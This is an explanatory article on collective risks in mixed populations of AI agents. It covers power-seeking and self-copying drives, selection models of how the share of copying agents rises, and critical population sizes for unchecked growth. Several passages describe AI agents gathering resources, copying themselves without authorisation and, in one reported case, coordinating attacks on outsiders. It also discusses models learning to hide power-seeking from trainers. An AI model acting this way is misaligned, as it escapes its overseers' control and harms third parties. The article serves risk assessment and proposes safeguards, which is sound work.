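# Collective risks in populations of AI agents with different drives

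## What it means for a population of AI agents to have different drives

Collective risks in populations of AI agents are harms that depend on how many agents there are, what kinds they are and how they affect one another. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools or acting on its surroundings. For example, it might repair a program by reading files, editing code and running tests until the tests pass. Companies already run agents in large groups. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI set about 10,000 of them to work at once on a single mathematical problem.

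In a hypothetical example, a hundred agents run on a cluster of shared machines. Eighty finish the tasks people give them and then stop. Fifteen gather computing resources, claiming spare processors and storage whether or not the current job needs them. Five copy themselves by setting up more working agents of their own kind. Researchers now test for this ability by checking whether the new agent can also copy itself.

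The three types of agent differ in their drives. A drive is an agent's lasting tendency to seek something, such as resources, survival or copies of itself, regardless of what produced the tendency or whether the agent has feelings. A mixed population is a set of interacting agents that do not all have the same drives, and its composition is the share of each type, here 80, 15 and 5 percent.

Crawley and Tanaka count active systems rather than machines or processes. Each system is a model together with its tools, memory and budget of computing resources. A controller and a dozen subagents count as one system if they act as one. A stolen file of model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour) counts only once it becomes a running system that can help to add more systems to the population.

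### Where a drive comes from

The plainest source of a drive is an instruction. An operator who tells an agent to keep forty processors in reserve at all times has given it a drive to gather resources. But the same instruction can affect different models differently. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave language models either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude and measured how often they cooperated in group games. In a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that everyone shares, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68% of the time under the collective attitude and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 39%. This gap presumably reflects how the companies trained the models.

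Training can also produce a drive that nobody intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Trying to train such a tendency away is also risky. Gaining power often leads to results that trainers reward, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, so punishing the power-seeking they notice could teach a system to seek power where nobody is looking.

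A third source of drives is the software around the model. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model is not much of an agent on its own. It becomes one when a user states an objective, the model drafts a plan, and a surrounding program carries out the plan and feeds the results back. That program can itself supply a drive. If it starts another agent like the first whenever the queue of work grows too long, the system copies itself, even though copying is not part of the model's training or instructions. Behaviour alone often doesn't show where a drive came from. The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reproduced without instructions to do so, which could be due to their training or the rules of their simulated world.

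The last source is usefulness. Some things help with almost any goal, so an agent might seek them as a means even if no one asked it to.

### Omohundro's argument, and why it may not cover every agent

The computer scientist Omohundro made the classic case for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games.

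1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Its internal design makes no difference.
2. Such a system has reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and others can exploit the flaw for money. A system that can rewrite itself will remove flaws of this kind. In the limit it acts so as to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a score.
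3. The chess robot's score depends on games won. If somebody unplugs it, it wins no more games, so an action that prevents the unplugging scores higher than one that allows it.
4. More computing power and more money mean better chess, so acquiring them scores well too.
5. Nothing in the score counts against theft or injury, so nothing holds these actions back.

Copying follows from the third step. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement, Omohundro reasons that a system with copies in several places loses less when one fails, and that several copies may achieve more than one. He calls all these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

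The argument implies that a capable enough task finisher in the cluster will also gather resources and copy itself, as a means to finishing tasks. If that held for every agent, the three types would no longer be distinct, and the split of 80, 15 and 5 would only describe agents not capable enough to work out what helps them achieve their goals.

The main reason for doubt is that an action can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals weighs them against each other. The chess robot has only one, so the argument depends far more heavily on its fifth step than it seems to. Omohundro partly concedes this, since his own remedy is to add concern for others to the utility function.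 The two men disagree about how much work it takes to give a machine such concerns. Thorstad thinks language models already have considerable moral understanding. He reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. That is weak evidence of what an agent does on a long task with real tools.

Other philosophers have treated the question formally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and asks what an ideally rational agent would then choose. He finds no general bias towards survival or resource acquisition. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding anything. He does find weaker biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present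 desires, and towards choices that leave more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the bias towards keeping one's desires, holding that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Tarsney takes a middle position. He proves that power is useful for most goals in a precise sense, but also that nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer for those with a real chance at near-absolute power.

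Thorstad disputes a very strong claim, that many agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. Much milder power-seeking can cause trouble on a shared cluster. An agent that keeps a few extra processors in case the next job is large is still a gatherer, and most designers wouldn't think to give it a scruple against doing so. The objections therefore don't rule out a modest version of Omohundro's drives. They do show that we can't infer an agent's drives just from the fact that it has goals, so somebody has to measure the mix of drives in a real population.

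### Change in numbers and change in kind

A population can change in size or in composition. If the cluster's owner doubles the machines and fills the new ones with the same mix, the population grows to 200 agents but its composition stays the same. Ecology, the study of how populations grow and shrink, deals with changes in size. Crawley and Tanaka deliberately isolate this kind of change by holding the mix of agents fixed in their model and asking only whether additions outpace losses. Additions can be copies of existing agents, newly deployed models, or existing systems that the population recruits.

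Suppose instead that every copier sets up one more copier each week, and nothing else happens. After four weeks the 5 copiers have become 80, the total has risen to 175, and the copiers' share has gone from 5% to about 46%. Evolutionary theory studies this kind of change in which types are common. The change does not require the population to grow. If the owner had kept the total at 100 by shutting down agents at random each week, the copiers' expected share would have risen in much the same way.

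*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions for evolution by natural selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes a textbook version with four, each of which has a counterpart in software.

- Copying: an agent starts another working agent, or a person or an automatic script does it.
- Inheritance: the new agent resembles its parent more than it resembles a random member of the population. Weights, written instructions, stored notes and tool permissions can all carry the resemblance. Lewontin leaves the mechanism open and expressly allows cultural inheritance, so a set of instructions that one agent passes to another would do.
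- Variation: agents differ in something that they can pass on. Perfect copying preserves differences but creates none, so new ones have to come from edited instructions, retrained models or the notes that agents accumulate. Godfrey-Smith sees no need for variation to be random, so deliberate edits qualify.
- Unequal success: agents with one version of the trait leave more successors on average, and the trait is the reason. If copiers spread only because they happened to start on machines that nobody checked, the composition shifts by luck.

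Biologists call the average number of successors fitness, and for software the period over which successors are counted matters. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split in two, one every day and the other every two days. Each individual leaves two offspring, so counting offspring per individual shows no difference. But the fast type multiplies by 2 each day and the slow type by about 1.41, so after ten days, one of each has become 1,024 of the fast type and 32 of the slow. An agent that takes a minute to set up a successor has the same kind of advantage over one that takes an hour.

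Deletion alone is a borderline case. If the owner shuts down gatherers more often than finishers and no agent leaves a successor, the mix of agents changes, but Godfrey-Smith regards such culling as only one part of natural selection.

The conditions for selection do not include scarcity or the absence of a chooser, though people often assume they do. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two bacterial strains even in an excess of broth, provided that they divide at different speeds. Godfrey-Smith treats the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for biological theory, so the conditions can hold both in a breeder scenario, where people decide which AI systems to copy and by what standard, and in an ecosystem scenario, where no one decides and whatever persists and spreads becomes common.

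### How a group can fail when its members do not

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. The report's own experiment used two versions of the language model GPT-3.5. One was fine-tuned (given extra training) on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment shows that two drivers can each follow the correct rule and still block the ambulance, but the researchers built in the conflict, so the failure rate is little guide to how often this happens on real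 roads.

Conflict, in the report's broad sense, is any case where agents with different but partly overlapping goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for the others. One of the report's examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user, but a thousand assistants doing the same would leave diners without tables and restaurants half empty. The same kind of conflict would arise on the cluster if gatherers held idle processors while finishers waited in line.

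Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. German petrol stations began widely adopting self-adjusting pricing software in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite investigations that found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Software can arrive at higher prices without being instructed to collude, because they are profitable.

Hammond and colleagues expect agents to miscoordinate less as they get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this warning. Agents repeatedly decided whether to try for a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. More sophisticated agents did better or worse as a group depending on the ratio of capacity to population, which tests of a single agent don't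 include.

The report lists seven factors that can cause these failures, of which selection pressures bear directly on drives. It compares training a model to the development of a single organism. It compares the way developers, customers and regulators choose which models to use, ban or copy to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. Software can change much faster than animals, since people and programs can rewrite and recombine its parts almost at will. Hammond and colleagues worry that choosing agents by how well they do relative to others will favour aggression and deceit, that human-written training data will pass on human habits such as vengefulness, and that agents which exploit each other's weaknesses will push each other to develop new and unwanted abilities. Much of this rests on analogy with human evolution, and they acknowledge that the effects of different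 training methods on cooperation and conflict are largely unknown.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, said that most of these dynamics had yet to emerge. By October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka could cite agents at OpenAI that had set up a message board on the company's internal systems, shared the security holes they found and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outsiders. Such cooperation is another reason why passing safety tests individually does not show that agents are safe as a group. Many agents dividing up the work may be able to complete a task that none could complete alone. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that attacking a small group in tests, to see what it can be made to do, cannot guarantee that a larger group is safe.

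The mix of agents in a population can also change after it is tested. When the example cluster is tested on its first day, one agent in twenty copies itself. Four weeks later nearly one in two does, although every individual agent behaves exactly as it did in the test. Judging a group by its members can also overstate the risk. If the owner finds and removes new copies faster than the copiers can make them, an agent that would multiply on an unguarded network never becomes common on this one.

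## Mathematical models of when a population of agents grows without limit

A population of agents grows when additions exceed losses. Suppose each agent on a network tries once a week to set up another, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each week a fifth of the agents also disappear, because their budgets run out, their permissions expire or somebody shuts them down. A population of 100 agents then gains 10 and loses 20 in the first week, a decline of 10%. A population of 10,000 shrinks at the same rate but takes longer to die out.

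Crawley and Tanaka write this case as

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

Here N is the number of agents, τ (tau) is the time one attempt takes, q is the chance that a single agent's attempt succeeds, κ (kappa) is the average number of agents a success adds, and μ (mu) is the fraction of agents that disappear during one attempt. N multiplies additions and losses alike, so it doesn't affect the percentage growth. The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. In the example, κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, so agents that succeed less than 20% of the time die out. Agents that succeed more often take off, meaning that additions keep exceeding losses until something outside the population stops the growth. If agents always worked alone, anyone who knew μ/κ could predict whether the whole population would take off by testing one agent.

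### Agents that pool their work

In the collaborative version of the model, all N agents join in a single attempt during each interval, and the chance of success, p(N), depends on how many they are:

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu]$$

A success now adds κN agents, or κ for each member of the group. The break-even success rate is still μ/κ, but a group may now reach it by growing.

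Crawley and Tanaka work out how p rises with N by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, most of which do not lead to success.

1. Each further step multiplies the number of possible paths by B, so the work needed to search to depth d grows roughly as $B^d$. Turned round, the depth that a group can reach grows with the logarithm of the work it can do.
2. Each small increase in depth resolves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise have failed. The chance of failure therefore falls exponentially with depth, at a rate ρ (rho).
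3. The agents explore different branches and share what they find, so the useful work they do is proportional to N.

Together these steps give

$$1 - p(N) = (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\rho}{\ln B}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate that somebody has measured in a group of size $N_{\text{ref}}$. The exponent β (beta) is the collaboration gain: every doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by $2^{-\beta}$. Setting p equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical population size, above which the population grows and below which it shrinks:

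$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula applies only when κ is larger than μ. Otherwise losses match or exceed additions even when every attempt succeeds, so no population can grow.

The second step is the doubtful one. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that it doesn't follow from the existence of a search tree. It also implies that a large enough group will succeed at almost anything. If half of all attempts were hopeless no matter how many agents took part, p would level off at 50%, and if the break-even rate were above 50%, there would be no critical size.

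### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory tests a group of 16 agents and finds that 10% of its attempts to add agents succeed, where break-even is 20% and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The tested group shrinks and so looks safe, but a group of 500 of the same agents would grow, because the break-even group size is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

The collaboration here is weak. With a gain of 0.035, doubling the group removes only 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure, so the success rate creeps up from 10.0% at 16 agents to 12.2% at 32 and 14.3% at 64, and it passes 20% just before 512. Because the curve is so flat, a small shift in the break-even line moves the crossing point a long way. Changing one input at a time gives these critical sizes:

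| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| Collaboration gain halves to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| Losses fall by a quarter (break-even at 15%) | 82 |
| Losses rise by a quarter (break-even at 25%) | 2,930 |
| Losses double (break-even at 40%) | 1.7 million |
| Sixteen agents succeed 12% of the time, not 10% | 244 |

The last row makes the formula hard to use. If a laboratory ran 100 attempts with 16 agents and 10 succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17%. The critical size could then be anywhere from 46 to 2,170, even if the laboratory knew everything else exactly.

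Growth above the threshold can also be slow. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, a population of 1,024 grows by about 2% per attempt and one of 10,000 by about 8%. The model predicts that growth speeds up to κ − μ, here 80% per attempt, as success becomes certain, but at this gain a population would need more than 300 million agents to succeed even half the time. "Take-off" accurately describes growth that doesn't stop by itself, but it suggests faster growth than the model produces with these values.

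Luck also affects whether a population grows, because the equation follows the average over many possible histories and a real population has only one. In this model, each attempt succeeds or fails for all agents at once. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. A population exactly at the threshold that has ordinary luck, with one success in five attempts, ends up at 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 74% of its starting size. The average stays constant only because a few lucky histories grow enormously. With these values, a typical history grows only if the population has about 7,800 agents, rather than 463. If additions and losses per attempt are both ten times smaller, that number drops to about 615. Luck can also carry a small population past the threshold of 463, since one success turns 300 agents into 540. The critical size is therefore better read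 as a range over which the odds of growth change than as a strict cutoff.

### Goldfish and the Allee effect

Ecologists have long known of such thresholds. In 1932 Allee and Bowen put goldfish in water containing poisonous colloidal silver and found that fish in a group survived longer than a fish alone. Later work found that African wild dogs catch prey less efficiently in small packs, and that wind-pollinated plants set less seed when they grow far apart. The tendency of individuals in some species to do better in larger groups is now called the Allee effect.

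An Allee effect is weak if small populations grow more slowly than large ones but still grow. It is strong if populations below some critical size shrink, and only a strong effect gives a result like 463. The goldfish experiment by itself doesn't show either kind, because it measured how long fish survived and not whether births made up for deaths. A larger group can help its members in one way without increasing the population's overall growth rate, for instance if the group also runs short of food.

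The analogy with agents is also imperfect because company reduced losses among the goldfish, whereas in Crawley and Tanaka's model it increases additions and leaves the loss rate unchanged. Company might well have both effects among agents, for example if they restart one another after a shutdown, and the critical size would then be lower than the formula gives.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the same field as Crawley and Tanaka. It derives three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

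### Scarcity and detection

The model assumes that κ stays constant, so the ten-thousandth agent is as easy to add as the tenth. But κ cannot stay constant indefinitely, because every agent needs computing power and the supply is limited. Logistic growth is the usual way to represent this limit. It multiplies growth by 1 − N/K, where N is the population and K is the largest population the environment can support. This factor is close to 1 when N is small, so it has little effect, and it falls to zero as N reaches K.

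Crawley and Tanaka say that κ should become a function of N if resources run short. Putting the logistic factor into their equation gives

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)p(N) - \mu\right]$$

If the worked example has room for only 100,000 agents, the critical size rises only slightly, from 463 to about 480. A population above that size grows until it reaches about 36,000, where additions have fallen to the level of losses. It stops well short of 100,000 because agents keep disappearing and must be replaced. With room for only 10,000 agents, the population shrinks from every starting size, because success rises so slowly with population size that scarcity sets in before the group is successful enough to grow.

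Growth "without limit" always means growth up to a limit that the model leaves out. That limit would not remove the risk, because 36,000 unauthorised agents would be a serious problem even if their number levelled off.

The assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group matters just as much. It fits cases where a success gives the group access to something all its members can use. If a success instead adds a fixed 50 agents, because there is only room for that many behind any one gate, the threshold disappears. Small groups grow and large ones shrink, so the population in the example settles at about 30.

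The model also holds the loss rate μ constant. This fits losses from expiring budgets and permissions, which do not depend on how many other agents there are. It fits detection badly, because a thousand agents give defenders more chances to notice a pattern than ten do. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in numbers raises the success rate by six or seven percentage points. If every tenfold increase also added 35% of the original loss rate, the break-even line would rise by seven points each time and the success rate would never reach it. Crawley and Tanaka mention letting μ vary with N as a natural extension but do not work it out.

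### A fixed mix of agents

Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of agents fixed so that one average can stand for the whole group. In a mixed population, that average hides differences between agents. In the example cluster, only the copiers try to add agents, so only they count towards the threshold of 463, unless the others help them. If 5% of the agents were copiers, the cluster would need about 9,300 agents to reach the threshold. At 46%, the share that copiers reached after four weeks of unchecked copying, it would need about 1,000. A population can therefore cross the threshold without growing if its share of copiers rises.

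### Whether more agents get more done

The model predicts a threshold because it assumes that groups become more capable as they grow, and researchers have tested versions of this assumption many times. In the largest test, reported in *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild a well-known program from scratch without internet access. With no central controller to assign work, the agents claimed sub-tasks, posted their findings and merged their code into a shared store. For the document converter pandoc, the version built by one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. In the largest group, several agents took on the same specialised roles, so the work did not depend on any one of them.

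These figures correspond to a collaboration gain of about 0.06 between 1 and 128 agents and 0.04 between 128 and 1,024. That is in the same range as the worked example, but the gain declines here, while the model holds it constant. Averaged over five programs, the gain rises and then falls, from 0.008 between 1 and 8 agents to 0.055 between 8 and 32 and 0.023 between 32 and 128. Applying the formula to tests of only 1 and 8 agents would have predicted a pass rate of 22.5% for 128 agents, but the actual rate was 28.8%. This is the best evidence available for Crawley and Tanaka's warning that small tests can mislead, though it counts against the exact shape of their curve. It also comes from writing software and measures the share of tests passed, which is different from the probability that an attempt to add agents succeeds.

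In other experiments, adding agents helped little or made performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups of up to four in 260 configurations. The effect ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, to a 70% decline on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. The average change was −0.3%. Where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to reduce performance.

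Kim and colleagues gave every configuration the same total amount of computation, so four agents had to share what a single agent would have had. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, as in the software experiment by Zhan and colleagues, every new agent brings its own budget. The results of Kim and colleagues are therefore little evidence about whether a population becomes more capable as it and its resources grow, but they do show that the kind of task matters enormously. Setting up a new agent seems to involve some work that divides well among agents and some that must be done in order. Many agents can look for an opportunity at once, but obtaining what the new agent needs, configuring it and checking that it works come one after another.

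Other results suggest that groups can become too large for the way they are organised. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a single agent solved 38 of 89 tasks at least once in three runs, a medium-sized system solved 47 and a large one only 39. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked and then fell sharply as the number of agents grew, and that adding agents never helped small models. In one of the simulations in *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026), going from 100 to 500 agents raised a score for realism from 81.8% to 82.0%, but the agents also became more alike, so 500 of them would explore fewer than 500 different branches.

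Crawley and Tanaka work out what such bottlenecks would do to the example.

- If agents duplicate some of one another's work, so that useful work grows as N to the power 0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,714. Somebody who has fitted the gain to measured success rates need not make this correction, since the measurements already include the duplication.
- If useful work levels off, because every result has to pass through one evaluator for instance, the critical size is about 550 when the levelling sets in at around 1,500 agents. Below a gain of about 0.026, no population grows.
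- If crowding makes large groups do less in total than medium-sized ones, with the peak again at 1,500, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Above that it shrinks back.

The last case would be good news, but it applies only if the crowding is unavoidable. Agents that can split into separate teams, or leave some members idle, would reach the plateau instead. Better organisation can also remove crowding that looked inherent. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), gains continued up to 128 agents in a system that limited how much of the shared messages each agent read, while other designs levelled off or declined. Adding a broken agent to seven working ones did not change that system's score.

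Whether such gains continue into the thousands of agents is disputed. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that large swarms bring dramatic increases in capability. But reaching the threshold does not require a dramatic increase. In the worked example, a rise from 10% to 20% over nearly five doublings is enough.

### What has been measured

No one has published a measurement of p(N) for adding agents to a population, which is the task in the model. The closest available data are OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol in groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to two of the benchmarks, at five settings for how long the model reasons. The fitted gain was between 0.025 and 0.069 on a test of software security, and between 0.113 and 0.328 on a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Three group sizes are too few to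 distinguish this curve from many others, and Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a check that the data do not contradict the model. Even if the fits are taken at face value, the range from the security test alone gives critical sizes from about 88 to 1,780 in the worked example.

Less is known about the formula's other parameters. κ, μ and τ depend on how much room a success opens up, how quickly defenders find and remove agents, and how long an attempt takes. No published values exist for any of them outside laboratory settings. The 20% break-even rate in the example is an illustration. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

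Companies also use far more agents at once than they test. OpenAI's published group results on security-related tasks stop at 16 agents, but the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. Anthropic wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that it still had "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents interact at scale.

### Raising numbers in steps

Crawley and Tanaka make two proposals to close this gap. In population pacing, a laboratory gradually adds agents, measures at each step how capability changes with population size, and keeps deployments below its estimate of the critical size. Ecological red teaming means testing in a controlled environment whether a population can expand, rather than only what a group of fixed size can do. It would measure p at several population sizes, along with κ and μ. Because more capable agents have a lower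 critical size, the laboratory would have to repeat the exercise for every new generation of models.

They say that such tests are expensive but give no price. Measuring a success rate near 20% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 400 attempts. If each attempt lasts six hours, like the runs by Zhan and colleagues, 400 attempts would take roughly 38,400 agent-hours with 16 agents, 1.1 million with 463, and 24 million with 10,000. The cost may rise more slowly than these figures, because each agent in a group can do less. In OpenAI's results, 16 agents together produced only about four and a half times as much text as one agent on the security test, and about seven times as much on the web test. Each run would also yield more information if the tests counted how many steps a group completes, not just whether the whole attempt succeeds.

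Testing at intermediate sizes and extrapolating takes even fewer resources, but the uneven gains in the software experiment show how inaccurate extrapolation can be. For a deployment of 10,000 agents, a test with 1,000 is much better than a test with 16, but it still requires guessing how the population will behave at ten times the tested size.

A laboratory can measure p on its own machines, but κ and μ depend on the networks that agents might reach and on the people who defend them. A closed test can only imitate these, and if its defenders are more alert than real ones, its estimate of the critical size will be too high. This is a weakness of pacing as a safeguard, but it also suggests an easier measure, which is to find and shut down unauthorised agents faster. When collaboration gains are small, the critical size is extremely sensitive to losses, as the jump from 463 to 1.7 million in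 the example shows. Doubling the speed of shutdown might then achieve more than any precise estimate of the threshold. The advantage shrinks as agents get better at working together. At a gain of 0.155, doubling the losses raises the critical size only from 34 to about 220.

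## Mathematical models of how the mix of drives changes

A critical population size calculated for one mix of agents no longer applies when the mix changes, which happens whenever some types leave more successors than others. The models in this section count time in generations. Each agent lasts one generation and is then replaced by its successors, and an agent that keeps running counts as its own successor.

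### The replicator equation

Write $x_i$ for the share of type i in the population and $w_i$ for its fitness, or average number of successors. One generation later its share is

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average fitness of the whole population. A type gains share if it does better than average and loses share if it does worse. If agents come and go continuously, the same rule becomes the replicator equation:

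$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here $f_i$ is the growth rate of type i and $\bar f$ is the average growth rate.

Suppose that 1% of a population of agents leave an average of 1.2 successors each per generation and the rest leave 1.0. The ratio of the first type to the second then grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, and 50 generations multiply it by $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, which brings it to about 92 to 1. The first type then makes up about 99% of the population.

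The slower agents have lost nothing in absolute terms. There are still 9,900 of them, alongside some 910,000 of the faster type.

### How selection raises an average

Suppose that the faster type attempts forbidden copying in 10% of its tasks and the slower type in 1%, and that these attempts do not affect the number of successors.

| Generation | Share of the faster type | Average rate of forbidden copying |
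|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 25 | 49% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 94% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 99% | 9.9% |

The average has risen ninefold although no agent has changed its behaviour. The faster type may also succeed for some reason other than the forbidden copying. Perhaps it finishes jobs sooner, so people deploy it more often and its other habits, including the copying, spread too.

In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026), an independent researcher, derives how long such an average will stay below a limit. If a developer approved this population because its average was below 2%, the average would exceed that limit once the faster type made up more than 11% of the population, which happens in the 14th generation.

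The speed of the change follows from a result that biologists call the Price equation. When successors inherit their type exactly, the average of any trait z changes in one generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how strongly fitness and the trait vary together across the population. If they are unrelated, the trait's average does not change. In the example, the average rises by only 0.02 percentage points in the first generation, because nearly all the agents are of one type and there is little variation to select from. It rises by 0.4 points per generation when the two types are equally common, so someone who watches only the average would get little warning of the faster rise.

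Imperfect inheritance slows the process and can stop it before it is complete. Cadotte's version of the equation allows some successors to differ in type from their parent. If 5% of the faster type's successors were of the slower type, the faster type would level off at 70% of the population. If more than one in six were, the faster type would die out, because each member's average of 1.2 successors would include fewer than 1.0 of its own type. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* found a similar result in a simulation of 512 users who copied the AI assistants of more successful users. With occasional random changes, no single type took over, and the mix kept fluctuating around a typical composition.

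A rare type also needs time to become common. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove for a related model that this delay grows with the logarithm of the type's initial rarity. In the example, starting ten times rarer adds nearly 13 generations. A type that starts at 1% takes about 25 generations to reach half the population, while one that starts at one in a million takes about 76, or about three days if a generation lasts an hour.

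A very rare type may die out by chance before it gets that far. If each agent's number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.2, a single agent's line has a 69% chance of dying out. With 100 such agents at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is negligible. Cadotte also proves that, in a population of fixed size with randomly chosen parents, the replicator equation overstates the expected total of forbidden copying if the more dangerous type is fitter, and understates it if that type is less fit.

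Agents can also change the mix by changing their own behaviour, without copying themselves. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) notes that when many agents learn by repeating whatever has earned rewards, their collective behaviour approximately follows the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness. Learning can be much faster than selection. In Lo and Zhao's model, each generation of learning agents closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes on the improvement. If that fraction is a tenth, half of the gap is gone in seven generations, even if no agent behaved in the best way at the start. But Lo and Zhao assume that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction, so the comparison is biased in favour of learning.

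The replicator equation is also a crude description of real agents. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, recommend it for studying mixtures of people and simple AI agents, but warn that real agents vary in ways that are hard to capture in a few types. Such models usually treat agents as independent, but many agents may act together for one owner. If the owner changes the agents' instructions, the mix of drives can shift suddenly without any selection.

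### Growth through interaction

So far each type's fitness has been a fixed number. Suppose instead that gatherers and copiers each leave 0.8 successors of their own type, and that each also adds 0.3 agents of the other type. A gatherer that has claimed more machines than it can use might start copiers on them, and a copier that reaches a new network might start gatherers to supply it. With g gatherers and c copiers, the next generation is

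$$\begin{pmatrix} g' \\ c' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} g \\ c \end{pmatrix}$$

If gatherers are tested alone and any copiers they start are removed, their number falls by 20% per generation. The same happens to copiers in the reverse test. But together, 100 gatherers and 100 copiers become 80 + 30 = 110 of each, then 121, and so on. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, is the long-run growth factor of the whole population.

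The growth comes from gatherers and copiers starting each other. A single gatherer's own line of gatherers dies out after adding up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., or 5 agents. Those five start 1.5 copiers between them. Each copier's line also dies out, but it starts 1.5 gatherers first. One gatherer therefore leads to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 new gatherers through copiers.

Two types that would each die out alone will grow together if the product of their contributions to each other (here 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) exceeds the product of their shortfalls (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The contributions can be very unequal. Both types would still grow if each gatherer added 0.9 copiers and each copier added only 0.05 gatherers. But if copiers added no gatherers, both types would eventually disappear.

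Cadotte gives a similar matrix and distinguishes it from a case in which neither type can start agents of the other. There, each type only makes it easier for the other to reproduce, for instance by sharing credentials or storage, so the benefit depends on how many partners are around. In Cadotte's example, with numbers counted in thousands, each type has a fitness of 0.75 alone, and this rises towards 1.5 as its partner becomes common:

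$$w = 0.75 + 0.75\,\frac{n}{1 + n}$$

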